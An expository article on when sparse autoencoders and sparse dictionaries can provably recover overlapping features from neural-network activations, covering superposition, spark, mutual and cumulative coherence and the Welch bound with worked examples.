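# When sparse dictionaries can provably recover overlapping features from neural activations

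## Activations, feature directions and sparse dictionaries

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. A language model, which is a network that predicts text, does this at every position in the text. Each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The list that one layer produces at one position is an *activation*, a vector x of d numbers, where d is the width of the layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) mainly studies two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

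*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activation vectors as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to human readers. Examining a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time often helps little because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sparse dictionary methods instead describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, in the hope that each direction represents one property of the input. The most common such method is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that learns these directions from many activations. Whether an SAE finds the properties that the original network represents, or just a convenient set of directions, is partly a mathematical question. Much of the relevant mathematics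 comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a vector with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. It has a direction, and a strength on each input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, indicating, for example, whether the text is a question or is about dogs. The number depends only on the text, so a feature in this sense can exist without any model.

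The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because a mixture such as "cat plus car" would qualify just as cat and car do. The second counts only properties that people can interpret, which excludes those a network has discovered but people do not yet understand. The third, which they adopted, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. The theorems of compressed sensing do not depend on the choice of definition, because they take the true directions as given and concern whether a method finds them. The choice matters when researchers test a method on a real model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

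The *linear representation hypothesis* states that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₙDₙ + e, or in short x = Dz + e.

Here Dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, zᵢ is the strength of that feature on the input, and e is the error, the part of the activation that the features don't account for. The n directions are the columns of a d-by-n matrix D, the *dictionary*, and the n strengths form the *code* z. Fixing every direction at length one removes an ambiguity, since doubling a direction and halving its strength would leave x unchanged.

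Well-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis concerns only how feature strengths determine the activation. It still holds if the strength of irony in a text depends on the words in a very complicated way, as long as irony contributes that strength times a fixed direction. A feature also doesn't have to fit on a single direction. In a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers judged that linearity in this sense matters more than whether each feature is one-dimensional.

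Most features are absent on most inputs. A sentence about football, for example, is unlikely to involve features for contract law or Bach. The *support* of a code is the set of features whose strengths are nonzero, and the *sparsity* k is the largest number of features active on one input. Published versions of the hypothesis differ in what they require. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the weighted sum approximate the activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) requires exact equality and adds three conditions: n is much larger than d, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and k is much smaller than n. Recovery theorems rely on conditions like these three, which an activation can fail to meet even if it is a weighted sum of feature directions.

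### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents n features and n exceeds d, some of their directions cannot be perpendicular to each other. This is called *superposition*. The *overlap* of two features is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their directions, which for unit vectors equals the absolute value of their inner product. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for directions on the same line. Overlaps need not be large, since Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions that fit into d dimensions with all pairwise cosines below a small fixed threshold can grow exponentially with d.

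Whether features are in superposition depends on the angles between their directions, so polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, though, and rotating them back separates the features without loss. Researchers also disagree about how much trained networks rely on superposition. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

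Overlap has a cost, which appears as soon as someone tries to read a feature's strength from an activation. The simplest reading is the inner product of x with the feature's own direction. Substituting the weighted sum for x gives

⟨Dᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ + (the sum over all j ≠ i of ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ zⱼ) + ⟨Dᵢ, e⟩.

The first term is the feature's strength. The middle term is *interference*, which every other active feature adds to the reading in proportion to its inner product with Dᵢ. The last term comes from the error.

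Shi and colleagues work through the smallest interesting case, three features in a plane whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The directions are D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and D₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), rounded, and every pair has inner product −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, and there is no error, then x = (2, 0) and the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. The readings for features 2 and 3 are not zero, even though those features are absent. If strengths can never be negative, this is easy to fix by replacing negative readings with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which gives the correct strengths 2, 0 and 0.

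If feature 2 is also active, with strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the readings become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The reading for feature 1 is now below its true strength, and the reading for feature 2 is 0 because the leak from feature 1 cancels it. A ReLU cannot recover feature 2. If all three features are active with equal strength, their contributions sum to the zero vector, which is also the activation when no feature is active, so no procedure can distinguish the two cases from the activation.

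The case with two active features illustrates all of the notation:

| Term | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Width | d | 2 |
| Number of features | n | 3 |
| Dictionary | D | columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Code | z | (2, 1, 0) |
| Support | | features 1 and 2 |
| Sparsity | k | 2, if no input activates all three |
| Activation | x | (1.5, 0.87) |
| Overlap | | 0.5 for every pair |

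The triangle works well with the ReLU because the inner products between its directions are all negative, so the ReLU sets the false readings to zero. If two directions had an inner product of +0.5 instead, a feature active at strength 2 would give its inactive neighbour a reading of 1, which the ReLU would not remove. Subtracting 1 from every reading before the ReLU would remove the false reading, but it would also reduce the true one from 2 to 1. Larger dictionaries face the same trade-off between false readings and shrunken true ones. Garg and colleagues proved that reading every feature by a fixed inner product requires a considerably wider layer than nonlinear methods do.

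### Overlap and co-occurrence

Two features overlap when their directions in the dictionary are separated by a small angle or are nearly opposite. This differs from *co-occurrence*, a property of the inputs, which means that two features are active on the same texts. Both are often loosely called "correlated features", which can cause confusion.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates overlap with marine biology and abstract algebra. Hardly any text concerns both, so a network can use the same dimensions for the two features, and their contributions will almost never mix in one activation. December and Christmas, a pair from Prieto and colleagues, illustrate co-occurrence. Texts that mention one often mention the other, regardless of the angle between the two feature directions in a network.

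The two can nevertheless influence each other. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress 12 features into a shorter list of numbers and then restore them. The features co-occurred in a cycle, like the months of the year, with each appearing mostly alongside its neighbours. This pattern stayed the same while the length of the list varied. When the list had fewer than six numbers, the network arranged the 12 directions in a circle, with co-occurring features side by side. From six numbers upwards, it used pairs of opposite directions instead. With 12 numbers, enough for every feature to have its own dimension, the directions were close to perpendicular.

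The circle appeared again in a larger network, which compressed the presence or absence of 10,000 words in Wikipedia text into 1,000 numbers. The months formed a ring, and "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December". Interference between such features can be useful. When "December" is active, it shifts the reading for "Christmas", usually toward the correct value. A large overlap may therefore reflect a real association between two features or only the need to fit many features into few dimensions, and the angle between them is not enough to tell which.

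### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation, converts it into a sparse code and tries to rebuild the activation from that code. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the two standard designs. Both begin with an *encoder*, which computes n scores, one per dictionary direction:

a = W(x − b) + c.

W is an n-by-d matrix, b is an offset that the decoder adds back, and c is a second offset, which one of the two designs omits. Each row of W is a probe for one feature. Cunningham and colleagues required each probe to equal its dictionary direction, whereas Gao and colleagues made them equal only at the start of training and then let them differ.

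A *sparsifier* then turns the scores into a code, ẑ, where the hat distinguishes the SAE's estimate from the true code z. The older design uses a ReLU, which alone may leave many small positive entries. Training therefore adds a penalty on the code's ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, so that each active entry increases the loss. In the TopK design, the sparsifier keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly.

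The *decoder* rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, x̂ = Dẑ + b. Training adjusts W, D and the offsets over a large number of activations to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁.

The first term, the *reconstruction loss*, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the ℓ1 penalty, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. TopK needs only the first term.

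The SAE could lower the penalty just by lengthening its directions and shrinking its code to match, so Cunningham and colleagues held the directions at length one. The penalty also pulls every strength towards zero. With a single direction and a true strength of 2, the loss for an estimate s is (2 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2, below the true strength. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK.

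In the triangle example, an SAE can return the wrong code even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose its probes and decoder columns are both the three true directions, and its offsets are zero. For the activation (2, 0), it returns the right code. For (1.5, 0.87), where the true code is (2, 1, 0), it returns (1.5, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.75. TopK with k = 2 gives the same result because the second-largest score is zero. The error comes entirely from the encoder, which scores each feature without accounting for which others are active.

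### From sparse coding to language models

The idea is older than its use on language models. In neuroscience, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that fitting a dictionary to natural images with a preference for sparse codes produces small oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Meanwhile, signal processing researchers developed methods for finding a sparse code in a known dictionary and proved theorems about when those methods succeed. Early SAEs worked directly on images and also found edges, according to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). Elhage and colleagues connected superposition to compressed sensing in 2022. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, then tested a simple SAE on artificial activations, each a mix of about five of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues applied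 the method to the Pythia models in 2023, and a year later Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million directions on activations from GPT-4.

In the Conjecture test, the learned directions closely matched the 512 true ones, even when the dictionary had several times as many columns as it needed. This somewhat surprised the researchers, understandably, because the loss does not compare the learned dictionary with the true one. When λ was too small, the same SAE achieved a low reconstruction loss with poor directions. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited directions and k = 1. It could reproduce every activation perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space, but it would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations. Researchers can detect such a failure in artificial data by comparing the learned directions with the true ones,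 but a language model's true directions are unknown, so there they must rely on an argument that the method could not have found anything else. That argument has to establish when a sparse dictionary, given only activations, must find the features that produced them.

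## What recovery means and when a sparse explanation is unique

People who say that a method recovers a network's features may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | Given | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Code recovery | the dictionary D and an activation x | only one sufficiently sparse code reproduces x |
| Dictionary recovery | many activations | only one dictionary explains them all with sparse codes |
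| Run agreement | two SAEs from separate training runs | their dictionaries nearly match, and so do their codes |
| Encoder accuracy | D, x and one particular encoder | the encoder returns the code that produced x |

None of these depends on the order or sign of the dictionary's columns, because renumbering the features, or reversing both a direction and the sign of its strength, doesn't change the activations they produce.

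### How the four claims relate

Encoder accuracy implies code recovery, because an encoder returns only one code per activation and so can be right on every possible input only if no two possible codes share an activation. Code recovery does not imply encoder accuracy. In the triangle example, (2, 1, 0) is the only code for the activation (1.5, 0.87) with no negative strengths and at most two active features, yet the SAE did not return it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders that learn one fixed rule for all inputs with procedures that solve for each input's code from scratch, and calls the difference in accuracy the *amortisation gap*.

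Code recovery does not imply dictionary recovery. Suppose two perpendicular features are always active together, in varying proportions. If their directions are known, both strengths can be calculated from each activation. But any two non-parallel directions in the same plane can also reproduce every activation with two active features, so the data can't determine which pair is right, however much there is. Dictionary recovery needs features that occur in varied combinations. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) gives general conditions under which it succeeds.

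Recovering the dictionary also doesn't guarantee recovering the code. If nearly every input activates just one of the triangle's three features, the activations fall along three rays and the directions are easy to identify. But on the rare input that activates all three equally, the code still can't be recovered. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that the problem can be much more widespread by constructing a dictionary for which any sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally well but selects different features on a nonzero share of inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries but select different features for the same input.

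An SAE can also learn a feature's direction but never activate it when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test by Bal (2026) in which 22 learned directions matched true features with a cosine above 0.9. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 stayed inactive whenever their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

Researchers can measure run agreement on a real language model, which gives it a practical advantage over the other claims. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as run agreement. Their definition requires that the two runs' dictionaries match within a small tolerance, and that their codes do too on almost every activation, after the same reordering and sign changes are applied to one run's dictionary and codes.

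If two runs each lie within some distance of the true answer, they lie within twice that distance of each other, so a large disagreement proves that at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Principal component analysis gives essentially the same answer on every run, but it can never return a dictionary of overlapping features because the directions it finds, those along which the data vary most, are perpendicular by construction. Agreement may also come from the starting point. Shi and colleagues cite one SAE variant whose reported stability arose because all runs began from the same dictionary, and so agreed perfectly before any training.

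### Spark and the uniqueness theorem

When there is no error, whether a known dictionary allows code recovery depends on which groups of its columns are *linearly dependent*. A group is dependent if some weighted sum of its columns, with weights not all zero, equals the zero vector. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent group.

The definition of spark resembles that of rank, the size of the largest independent set of columns, but the two can differ greatly. King (2025), in *k-Homogeneous Equiangular Tight Frames*, gives simple examples that add one column to d perpendicular ones, leaving the rank at d. If the new column points along the sum of the others, every set of d columns is independent and the spark is d + 1. If it duplicates an existing column, the spark is 2.

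Every code with at most k nonzero entries is the only such code for its activation if and only if the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k.

Suppose the spark of D exceeds 2k, and two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same activation. Then Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If it had any, they would be the coefficients of a linear dependence among at most 2k columns of D, which is impossible because the spark exceeds 2k. So z = z′.

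Now suppose the spark is 2k or less. Then some sum of at most 2k columns, with nonzero weights, equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side leaves at most k on each side. The two sides are equal, so two different codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same activation.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that if a code reproduces the activation exactly and has fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries, it must be the sparsest such code, however someone found it. Counting the active features is therefore enough to rule out every rival, whereas most searches over combinations can compare a candidate only with its close neighbours. The same reasoning gives the minimum number of active features in any other exact code. In a layer of width 512, the spark can be at most 513, because any 513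 vectors in 512 dimensions are dependent. If it reaches that maximum and a code has 20 active features, any other exact code must have at least 513 − 20 = 493.

Maximal spark is common. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a dictionary with independent random Gaussian entries has spark d + 1 with probability 1, which makes every code with up to d/2 active features unique. More generally, King reports that the dictionaries with maximal spark are open and dense among those that span the space. This means that an arbitrarily small change can give any spanning dictionary maximal spark, and that a dictionary with maximal spark keeps it under sufficiently small changes.

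Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extend the spark condition to trained networks. They consider a classifier whose correct labels depend on sparse hidden variables only through a compressed linear measurement of them. They assume that the measurement has spark above 2k, the network is at least as wide as the measurement, and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the part of the activation that affects the output is a linear function of the hidden variables, and changes to those variables leave it unchanged exactly when they leave the original measurement unchanged. Its spark is therefore the same, and each activation has a unique k-sparse code. The theorem explains how a network could come to satisfy the spark condition, but it assumes the condition for a measurement that nobody can observe in a language model.

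Even when the dictionary is known, checking the condition is usually impractical. A brute-force check that codes with five active features are unique in a dictionary of 1,024 directions would have to test every group of ten directions, about 3 × 10²³ groups. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* that computing the spark is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every dictionary would also solve many problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof converts a network of points and connecting lines into a matrix with one column per line. The matrix has a minimal dependent group of m(m − 1)/2 columns exactly when m of the points are all connected to one another, and finding such sets of points is a standard hard problem. However, a single small dependent group, once found, is easy to verify and proves that the spark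 is low.

### A close pair costs precision

The directions D₁ = (1, 0) and D₂ = (0.9, 0.44) have a cosine of 0.9, which puts them about 26 degrees apart. They overlap heavily but are linearly independent, because neither is a multiple of the other. If the dictionary contains only these two directions, every activation in the plane has only one code, and the two strengths can be calculated exactly when the activation contains no error.

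A small error in the activation can produce a larger error in the code when two features overlap this much. If the strength of feature 1 rises by t and that of feature 2 falls by t, the code moves by √2·t, but the activation moves by only t times the length of D₁ − D₂, which is √(2 − 2 × 0.9)·t, or about 0.45t. An error in the activation along D₁ − D₂ therefore produces an error in the code that is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.9), or about 3.2. For example, if the true code is (1, 1), an error of length 0.1 in that direction changes it to roughly (1.22, 0.78). An error of the same length along D₁ + D₂ would shrink slightly.

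For perpendicular directions the factor is 1, and for a cosine of 0.99 it is 10. In an isolated pair, the factor rises smoothly with overlap and becomes infinite only when the two directions coincide. In larger dictionaries, noise can also change which features appear in the sparsest code. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse codes under noise is generally unstable, and show that it becomes stable if the codes are sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

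### A dependent group destroys uniqueness

The three directions at 120 degrees have smaller overlaps, 0.5 for every pair, which is the lowest possible maximum for three directions in a plane. But they sum to zero, so even a perfectly precise measurement still cannot distinguish all three being active at equal strength from none being active.

The spark of the triangle is 3, the maximum in a plane, so the theorem guarantees unique codes only for k = 1. With two active features and strengths of either sign, uniqueness fails. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) has the codes (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2). Requiring nonnegative strengths, as SAEs with a ReLU do, eliminates the last two. So for nonnegative codes, a spark above 2k is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary.

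Requiring feature strengths to be nonnegative does not always make a sparse explanation unique. Consider ten directions in five dimensions, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 5. Each direction has the entry 0.69 in its pair's two positions and −0.13 in the other three. Every two of these directions have an overlap of exactly 1/3, the smallest possible for ten directions in five dimensions. When the features {1, 2} and {3, 4} are active at strength 1, the first four positions each receive one 0.69 and one −0.13, and the fifth receives −0.13 twice. Activating {2, 3} and {1, 4}, or {1, 3} and {2, 4}, gives the same result. This activation therefore has three equally sparse explanations, all with positive strengths and no features in common.

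The spark here is 4, so codes are certain to be unique only when a single feature is active. Ten random directions in five dimensions would almost surely have spark 6 and unique codes for two active features, although some pairs would overlap more. In *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices*, Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017) studied dictionaries like this one, whose largest overlap is as small as possible. They proved that such a dictionary has the lowest spark its overlap permits exactly when it contains a *regular simplex*, a group of s + 1 directions spread evenly over s dimensions, such as three directions 120° apart in a plane. They call dictionaries that contain a simplex the "worst of the best". The ten-direction example contains tetrahedra once some signs are reversed, and a large proportion of the known infinite families also contain simplices.

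Overlap between a pair of directions makes codes less precise, while linear dependence within a small group makes them non-unique. Spark does not detect near-dependence, which can greatly amplify error even when codes are unique. If the triangle's three directions are each tilted about 0.6 degrees out of their plane, all to the same side, they become independent and every code is unique. However, their sum has a length of only 0.03, and an error along it grows by a factor of about 58 in the code. The close pair's worst factor was only 3.2, even though its overlap was 0.9 and the pairwise overlaps here are still about 0.5. Because almost any small change can break an exact dependence, a high spark in a trained dictionary does little to show that codes will be accurate when activations contain error. Fickus and colleagues describe the restricted isometry property, which limits how much a dictionary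 can stretch or shrink sparse codes, as a "numerically robust notion of spark".

### The sparsest code and the network's code

A solver that always finds the sparsest code can still return the wrong features, even if the dictionary is correct and there is no error. Suppose we add a third direction to the close pair, D₃ = (0.22, −0.97), which points along D₁ − D₂. Then D₁ = D₂ + 0.45D₃, up to rounding. If the network activates feature 2 at strength 1 and feature 3 at strength 0.45, the activation is D₁, and the sparsest explanation is feature 1 alone. That explanation is unique among codes with one active feature, since the spark is 3, but the network used two. The theorem identifies the network's code only if that code is k-sparse, which depends on the network and can't be determined from the dictionary.

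When a method also learns the dictionary, it can make explanations sparser by adding directions. With a single direction for "red circle", a red circle takes one active feature instead of the two it takes with separate directions for "red" and "circle". A preference for sparsity can favor extra directions even when there are no features to combine. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) with artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, one for each true feature. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 directions achieved a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two. The comparison assumed infinite data, so the result was not due to a limited sample.

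Sparsity is thus an assumption about how the network represents its inputs, and uniqueness theorems cannot test it. To get evidence that a network uses a particular feature, researchers have to intervene by changing the feature's strength inside the network and measuring whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted.

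## Coherence: guarantees from pairwise overlap

Spark determines when sparse codes are unique, but computing it for a large dictionary is impractical, and it misses groups of directions that are almost dependent. Coherence gets around both problems by using only the overlaps between pairs of directions. The *mutual coherence* of a dictionary, written μ, is its largest pairwise overlap:

μ = the maximum of |⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩| over all pairs i ≠ j.

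A dictionary of 4,096 directions has about 8.4 million pairs, which a computer can check in seconds. The close pair from the previous section has μ = 0.9, the triangle has μ = 0.5, and the ten directions in five dimensions have μ = 1/3.

### From small overlaps to unique codes

Suppose an activation contains no error and comes from a code with k active features, where

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Under this condition, no other code with k or fewer active features gives the same activation, and two practical methods are guaranteed to find the correct code. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) adds the best-matching direction at each step and refits the strengths. Basis pursuit chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce the activation.

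The condition is equivalent to (2k − 1)μ < 1, so it requires every overlap in the dictionary to be below 1/3 for two active features, 1/5 for three, and 1/79 for forty.

Donoho and Huo proved the basis pursuit result in 2001 for dictionaries made of two sets of perpendicular directions. In 2003, Donoho and Elad extended it to general dictionaries, as did Gribonval and Nielsen. Tropp showed in *Greed is Good* (2004) that the same bound works for OMP. Bruckstein and colleagues caution that the two methods often behave differently in practice despite sharing this guarantee.

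The uniqueness part has a short proof. The inner products of any 2k directions form a 2k-by-2k matrix G, called the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1 because every direction has length one, and its other entries lie between −μ and μ. The *Gershgorin disc theorem* states that every eigenvalue of a matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that entry's row. Each row of G has 2k − 1 other entries, so this sum is at most (2k − 1)μ. Every eigenvalue of G is therefore at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ, which is positive when the condition holds.

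A sum of the 2k directions with weights c has squared length cᵀGc, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of G times ‖c‖². The sum can therefore be zero only if all the weights are zero, so any 2k directions are linearly independent and the spark exceeds 2k. By the spark theorem, every code with at most k active features is then unique.

The proof also limits how much errors can grow, which spark does not. If two codes with at most k active features differ by a vector of length t, their activations differ by at least t·√(1 − (2k − 1)μ). For the close pair and k = 1, this limits the growth to a factor of 1/√0.1, or about 3.2, as calculated earlier. The slightly tilted triangle could amplify an error 58 times. Its coherence is still about 0.5, so the theorem covers it only for k = 1, where the factor is at most about 1.4.

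### The bound is sharp

Wang and Shim (2011), in *A Simple Proof of the Mutual Incoherence Condition for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, show that recovery can fail once (2k − 1)μ reaches 1. Their example has 2k directions with inner product −1/(2k − 1) between every pair. These directions sum to zero, so the sum of the first k is the negative of the sum of the last k. Two different codes with k active features therefore produce the same activation, and no method can tell from the activation which code produced it.

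For k = 2, the four directions point to the corners of a tetrahedron. One of the two codes has negative strengths, which an SAE with a ReLU would rule out. But reversing the last k directions makes both codes positive without changing any overlap, so requiring nonnegative strengths does not improve the bound in general. The ten-direction example, whose ambiguous codes were all positive, is also exactly at the threshold for k = 2.

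Sharpness means that no weaker condition on μ alone is enough for every dictionary. A particular dictionary may still allow recovery with many more active features than its coherence guarantees.

### The smallest possible coherence

When n exceeds d, the overlaps cannot all be arbitrarily small. The *Welch bound* states that any n directions of length one in d dimensions satisfy

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

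A lower bound on the largest overlap follows from the Gram matrix of the whole dictionary. Since the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues of this n-by-n matrix are nonzero. The eigenvalues sum to n, the total of the diagonal entries, so their squares sum to at least n²/d. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum. The n diagonal entries are all 1, so the squares of the other n(n − 1) entries sum to at least n²/d − n. Their average square is then at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

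A dictionary can reach the bound only if all its overlaps are equal, as they are in the triangle and the ten-direction example.

For d = 768 and n = 4,096, the bound is

√(3,328/(768 × 4,095)) ≈ 0.0325.

This gives (1 + 1/0.0325)/2 ≈ 15.9, so the theorem cannot guarantee recovery beyond k = 15 for any dictionary of this shape. At k = 40 it would require every overlap to be below 0.0127, which is well under half the smallest coherence possible for this shape.

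SAEs often use more active features than this. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained SAEs with k = 64 on two small language models. The SAEs had 6,144 directions for activations of width 768 in one model, and 4,096 directions for width 512 in the other. The Welch bound limits the coherence guarantee to k ≤ 15 for the first and k ≤ 12 for the second.

### Random dictionaries and close pairs

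Most dictionaries have much higher coherence than the Welch bound. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, proved that the coherence of a matrix with independent random entries approaches 2√(ln n/d) as the matrix grows, provided that n doesn't grow too quickly relative to d. For the 768-by-4,096 shape, this formula gives 0.21. They also derived the distribution of the coherence around its limit, which puts the median for this shape at about 0.19.

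A guarantee for k = 3 requires a coherence below 0.2. According to that distribution, roughly four in five random dictionaries of this shape would qualify, and the rest would have a guarantee only for k = 2. A typical pair of random directions overlaps by about 0.04, but the theorem depends on the largest overlap among all 8.4 million pairs.

A single close pair can therefore remove most of the guarantee. If we replace two directions in a random dictionary with a pair whose cosine is 0.9, the bound becomes (1 + 1/0.9)/2 ≈ 1.06, so the theorem covers only k = 1. This limit applies to every code, even those that use neither direction.

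| Dictionary with d = 768 and n = 4,096 | Coherence | Largest guaranteed k |
|---|---|---|
| Any dictionary that reaches the Welch bound | 0.0325 | 15 |
| Random directions | about 0.2 | 2 or 3 |
| Random directions with one pair at cosine 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

SAE training does not necessarily keep directions apart. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, fine-tuned SAEs with and without a penalty on overlap, and the SAE without the penalty had the most overlap. They measured the sum of squared overlaps, which can fail to reveal a close pair. Adding one pair at cosine 0.9 to the random dictionary raises its average squared overlap by less than 0.01% but reduces the guarantee to k = 1.

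### Why width must grow as the square of k

When n is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d. The condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 then requires d to exceed roughly (2k − 1)², or about 4k² for large k. With the same ratio of features to width as the 768-by-4,096 example, a guarantee for k = 40 requires a width of at least about 5,070. Doubling k to 80 raises the minimum to about 20,500.

The square arises because the theorem allows for the worst possible interference. Suppose 40 features are active, each with strength 1 or −1, in a dictionary whose overlaps all equal 0.0325. Some choice of signs always makes every contribution to an absent feature's reading positive, so the reading is 40 × 0.0325 = 1.3, which is larger than the strength of any active feature. With random signs, most of the interference cancels, and its typical size is √40 × 0.0325, or about 0.21.

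Worst-case interference grows in proportion to k, whereas interference with random signs typically grows in proportion to √k. Since overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, d must grow as k² to keep the worst case small but only as k to keep the typical case small, apart from logarithmic factors. Coherence does not account for cancellation because it uses only the absolute values of the inner products. Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011) supplemented worst-case coherence with a second measure, average coherence, and derived near-optimal guarantees for noisy activations. These guarantees are probabilistic, so they do not cover every code.

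Extra structure in the dictionary can improve the worst-case bound, but only by a constant factor. For a dictionary made of two sets, each containing d mutually perpendicular directions, Tropp gives the condition k < 0.914/μ. In 768 dimensions, the coherence of such a dictionary can be as low as 1/√768, or about 0.036. The condition then guarantees recovery up to k = 25, compared with k = 14 from the general theorem. The largest guaranteed k still grows only as √d.

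### Cumulative coherence

Mutual coherence treats every pair as if it were as close as the worst one. *Cumulative coherence*, also called the Babel function, instead adds up the overlaps between one direction and several others:

μ₁(r) = the largest total overlap between any one direction and any r others.

For one other direction, this is just μ. For r others it is at most rμ, and it can be much smaller if only a few pairs are close. To compute it, one adds up the r largest overlaps for each direction and takes the highest total. Tropp proved that codes with k active features are unique, and that OMP and basis pursuit both find them, whenever

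μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

The two terms bound two effects of interference. Let s be the absolute strength of the strongest active feature. The other k − 1 active features can reduce the size of its reading by at most s·μ₁(k − 1), while all k can give an absent feature a reading of size at most s·μ₁(k). If the condition holds, the strongest feature's reading is larger than that of any absent feature, so OMP always selects an active feature first.

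The improvement can be very large. Tropp gives an example with an infinite sequence of directions, in which neighbours have inner product 1/5, directions two places apart have 1/25, and so on. The mutual coherence is 1/5, which guarantees recovery only up to k = 2. But the overlaps between one direction and any number of others total less than 2 × (1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 1/2, so the cumulative condition holds for every finite k.

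This example has infinitely many dimensions, so the directions are not crowded. In a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, the gain is smaller. Suppose each direction in the 768-by-4,096 dictionary overlaps by 0.3 with one neighbour and by at most 0.035 with every other direction. Mutual coherence then guarantees recovery only up to k = 2, while cumulative coherence guarantees it up to at least k = 7.

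However, cumulative coherence cannot raise the limit above k = 15. For r below √(n − 1), which is about 64 here, μ₁(r) is at least r times the Welch bound. The sum μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) is then at least (2k − 1) times the Welch bound, as before, so the required width still grows as k².

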